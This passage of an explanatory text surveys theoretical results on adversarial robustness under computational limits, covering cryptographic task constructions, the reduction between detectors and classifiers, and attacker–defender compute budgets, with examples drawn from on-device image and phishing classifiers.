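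Some software can act before its classifier has finished. A browser can show a page while still checking it for phishing, because a warning that arrives two seconds later is still useful if the visitor hasn't yet typed a password. A nudity filter can blur every incoming picture until the classifier has cleared it. The user waits a little longer for harmless pictures, but an attacker gains nothing by making the classifier slow. A scam-call detector can do neither, because holding back the caller's voice would interrupt the conversation and a late warning may be useless.

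## What theory says about defenders with limited computation

No defence tested so far makes a small, fast classifier reliably robust. Researchers may not have found the right method yet, or the task may be too hard for any method with limited computation. Theorists study this question using classification tasks they design themselves, because they can prove things about these tasks that nobody can prove about photographs.

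A developer could run into three different limits:

- **Data:** there are too few training examples to single out a robust classifier.
- **Learning:** the examples are sufficient, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
- **Running:** the developer has a robust classifier, but it takes too long to label an input.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considered the first two, as well as the possibilities that no robust classifier exists and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Six months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added the limit on running time.

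In most of this work, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A latency budget is much stricter, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still take an hour.

### How many examples are enough

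Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in principle, lack of data is often not what prevents robustness. In a simple version of their argument, the developer has a list of candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust. The developer discards every candidate that misclassifies a training example after some permitted change. A candidate that attackers can fool on at least 5 per cent of inputs has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of surviving n random examples. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, about 13,700 examples leave less than one chance in a thousand that any such candidate survives, but no computer could test that many candidates.

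Robust learning can still take more data than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task from Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to train an ordinary classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. For an image at Percival's input size, √d is about 390.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives a more pessimistic result for rules that are true only when every bit in a certain set is 1. It proves that no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn these rules robustly once an attacker can change slightly more than log n of the n input bits. If the set has 40 bits, for example, only one random input in 2⁴⁰ satisfies the rule, so the examples almost never show which bits matter. An attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it by flipping about 20 bits.

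The two results don't conflict, because their definitions of robustness differ. In the second, the attacker may change an input's true label, and the classifier has to give the new label. In the proof by Bubeck and colleagues, the classifier has to keep giving the original label, as an ad blocker should when an advertiser alters an ad.

### Tasks where learning takes too long

Bubeck and colleagues first built a task that is hard for algorithms that learn from averages over the data, which include most standard training methods. The two classes have the same random distribution in all but a few hidden directions. They differ clearly in those directions, but many of their averages still agree, so such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the difference. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, though the researchers expect those to fail too.

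Bubeck, Lee and colleagues then replaced this restriction on the algorithm with an assumption from cryptography. Their task is to tell random bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string (the seed) into a long one that looks random. The generator works like this:

1. Choose two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and multiply them to get N. The primes are the secret key.
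2. Use the seed to choose a starting number that is a square modulo N, meaning the remainder left when some square is divided by N.
3. Repeatedly take the square root modulo N that is itself a square, and output 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even.

With N = 77 = 7 × 11 and a starting number of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, and the output is 1100. The first root is 9 because 9² = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.

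Anyone who knows the primes can compute the roots quickly and check whether a string matches its seed. The researchers assume that no fast algorithm can reliably recognise squares modulo N without the primes. This quadratic residuosity assumption is standard in cryptography. It implies that no fast learner can do much better than guess, although the number of examples needed in principle grows only in proportion to the length of the key.

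A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. A 100-bit seed gives at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 10,000-bit strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from every output in thousands of places. Changing a few bits of a string therefore cannot move it from one class to the other.

The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary classification easy, the researchers add one bit to each input that gives its class. A learner can then classify every unaltered input correctly by reading that bit, but an attacker can fool that learner by changing the bit. The whole-page ad blocker had a similar weakness because it relied on the layout around an ad.

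*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) reports that, even with the key, the known fast classifier for this construction can handle only a small, fixed number of changed bits, because it has to try every combination of changes. For three changed bits in a string of 10,000, there are about 167 billion combinations.

The repair uses an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits change. Each input encodes a random string x and one extra bit. In one class the extra bit is F(x), where F is a function whose values look random to anyone without its key. In the other class it is the opposite bit. A classifier with the key decodes the input, computes F(x) and compares it with the extra bit. This classifier is fast and withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but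 no fast learner can find it. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

### Tasks where the robust classifier is too slow

Degwekar and colleagues also replaced F with a function g that is hard for everyone to compute. The label bit still makes ordinary classification easy, but once an attacker changes that bit, the classifier has to compute g(x). A robust classifier exists, but it can't be fast, however much data and computation the developer uses in training.

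This result is the closest theoretical counterpart to a latency budget, because its proof also works for time limits much tighter than polynomial time. Suppose g took a minute to compute on a phone, and no program could predict it better than chance in a tenth of a second. Then a classifier limited to a tenth of a second could not be robust on this task.

In another of their tasks, the time available affects how many changed bits the classifier can tolerate. The classifier has to tell the codewords of a random code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. With unlimited time, it can tolerate changes to about 0.1m of the m bits. The fast classifier they construct, which has a secret key, tolerates changes to about 0.1√m. For m = 10,000, that is 1,000 bits with unlimited time and 10 with the fast classifier.

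### Safety from attackers with limited computation

Limits on the attacker's computation can also help the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built a task in which small changes to the input can fool the classifier, but no fast attacker can find them.

One construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool, and attaches a digital signature to each input along with the public key that checks it. The new classifier rejects an input if the signature is invalid, so an attacker who changes the input has to forge a signature, which takes too long. An error-correcting code protects the key so that the attacker can't substitute a different one. An attacker with unlimited computation can still try every possible signature until one works. In a second construction, the classifier must always give a label.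 It makes almost no errors against attackers with limited computation, but is wrong about half the time against attackers with unlimited computation.

The value of this protection to an on-device classifier depends on how much longer an attack takes than a check. If forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ steps, an attacker who performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about ten trillion years. With a million times more computing power, the attacker would still need about ten million years. The attacker would therefore gain nothing by preparing offline, or by taking the app apart, since the classifier contains only the public checking procedure. But if a check takes a tenth of a second and an attack takes only 10,000 times as long, the attacker needs less than 17 minutes. The attacks on ad blockers and on Chrome are of this second kind.

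Signatures would not protect an ad blocker or phishing detector in this way. In the constructed task, inputs arrive already signed and the attacker may change only a limited number of bits. An advertiser or phisher creates the whole input, so they can make the adversarial changes before signing it with their own key. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the input since it was signed, not whether it is an ad or a phishing page.

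This kind of safety is impossible for some tasks. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that when the parts of an input are statistically independent, fast attackers can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the parts.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector may reject an input instead of labelling it, which seems easier than finding the right label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is small if computing time doesn't matter. Take a detector that labels an original input x correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either rejects the result or labels it correctly. It yields a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

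1. Run the detector on the input z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x, where every input the detector accepts gets the correct label. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

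Tramèr used this result to check published claims about detectors. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75 per cent under an l2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 per cent. Most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. Results for certified defences, which cannot overstate robustness, fit the theory well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37 per cent at double the budget, 8/255.

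A phone could not carry out the search in step 2. For a 48-by-48-pixel colour picture and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 6,912 colour values can take nine levels, so there are 9⁶⁹¹² pictures to search, a number with about 6,600 digits. Gradient steps might find an accepted picture much sooner, but they can fail, and an attacker could look for inputs on which they fail.

Tramèr notes that proofs of computational hardness for classifiers don't carry over to detectors, so a fast robust detector may exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. He still thinks strong claims about detectors deserve suspicion, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data.

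### Computation budgets for both sides

More recent theorems set explicit computation budgets for the attacker and the defender. They define a transferable attack more strictly than the experiments do, as a single procedure that fools every defender within a given budget, using inputs that those defenders cannot tell from natural ones. The attacker may send any input, not just a slightly altered one.

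Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every learnable classification task has a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark (a hidden behaviour that lets a model's maker prove ownership). They also derived a rule of thumb that a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence, if one exists, against an attacker with a budget of T.

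Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, removed the watermark from the list. For a budget S, at least one of two statements holds, ignoring constant factors:

- An attacker with budget S can fool every defender whose budget is well below √S.
- A defender with budget S can withstand every attacker whose budget is well below √S.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side picks a program. By a known theorem about such games, each side can play almost perfectly by choosing at random among a limited number of programs. The square root arises because about √S programs of size √S fit into a budget of S. If the game favours attackers, their random mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours defenders, their mixture can check an ordinary classifier. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mixture and the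 classifier disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

The guarantees are weak in practice. One version guarantees either an attack that makes every small defender err at least 10 per cent of the time, or a defence. The defence either errs on less than 25 per cent of the attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from its rate for natural inputs. A difference that small would not help a browser judge any one page.

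The budgets are also unrealistic. If a laptop performs 10¹¹ operations a second, the 10.7-minute attack on Chrome's image model takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations. The square of that is about 4 × 10²⁷, which would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second about 130,000 years. An attacker would need a similar advantage over the developer to guarantee the opposite outcome. When neither side has such an advantage, the theorem guarantees neither outcome. The defence also relies on a string that the attacker never sees, and a developer could not count on keeping it secret inside an app.

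More computation doesn't always help the defender. Głuch and colleagues describe a task in which a line divides points on a circle into two classes and half the inputs arrive encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and encrypts a point close to it, so the defender can't tell that it is a hard case. An attacker with a budget of about 100 units can beat a defender with a budget on the order of 10,000. The defender misclassifies about 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs but about 5 per cent of the attacker's. But if the possible classifiers form a simple enough family, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation.

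Gluch and colleagues also studied defences that compute more after seeing an input, as purification does. They proved that this extra computation can help in a task with many valid answers, where each answer has to continue a long calculation from the point the input has reached. A model fixed in advance eventually runs out of prepared answers, and an attacker can find that point by feeding the model its own outputs. A defender who computes after receiving the input can continue the calculation from that point.

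They found no such advantage for classification, because a defender can use the extra computation to check a fixed model's label instead of producing a new one. But the check still has to run on every input, so the result doesn't show that a phone could do without the extra time.

### Whether constructed tasks tell us about images

The main objection to this theory is that nobody needs to classify encrypted points or the output of a pseudorandom generator. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural data. They add that the question is hard even to state precisely, because researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

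Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that no fast learner can find would yield a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary images were a source of cryptography, so they suggest that a fast learning method for natural tasks probably exists but hasn't been found. Their proof uses a strict definition of hardness, in which one fast attacker defeats every fast learner, so learning a robust image classifier could still be hard in a milder sense without providing any cryptography.

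Garg and colleagues defend constructed examples as proof of what is possible. Before their work, nobody had proved that limits on an attacker's computation could help a classifier. They also point out that the number of ways to change an input grows exponentially with its size, so there could be a wide gap between the adversarial examples that exist and those an attacker can find. But current attacks on undefended image classifiers find adversarial examples within a few gradient steps, which suggests that these classifiers don't benefit from such a gap.

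For images, the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of learning time. Tramèr notes that adversarial training can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so there is enough computation to fit those examples, and the classifiers fail on new ones. This is compatible with the proof that few examples suffice in principle, because a learner that could search far more thoroughly might need fewer examples than today's methods do.

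People recognise pictures in a fraction of a second despite small perturbations, so a robust classifier for natural images seems to exist. But a human brain has around 100 trillion connections, while Percival's network takes up 1.76 MB. Nobody has proved how much computation a robust classifier needs per image, so we don't know whether one could run within a phone's latency budget.
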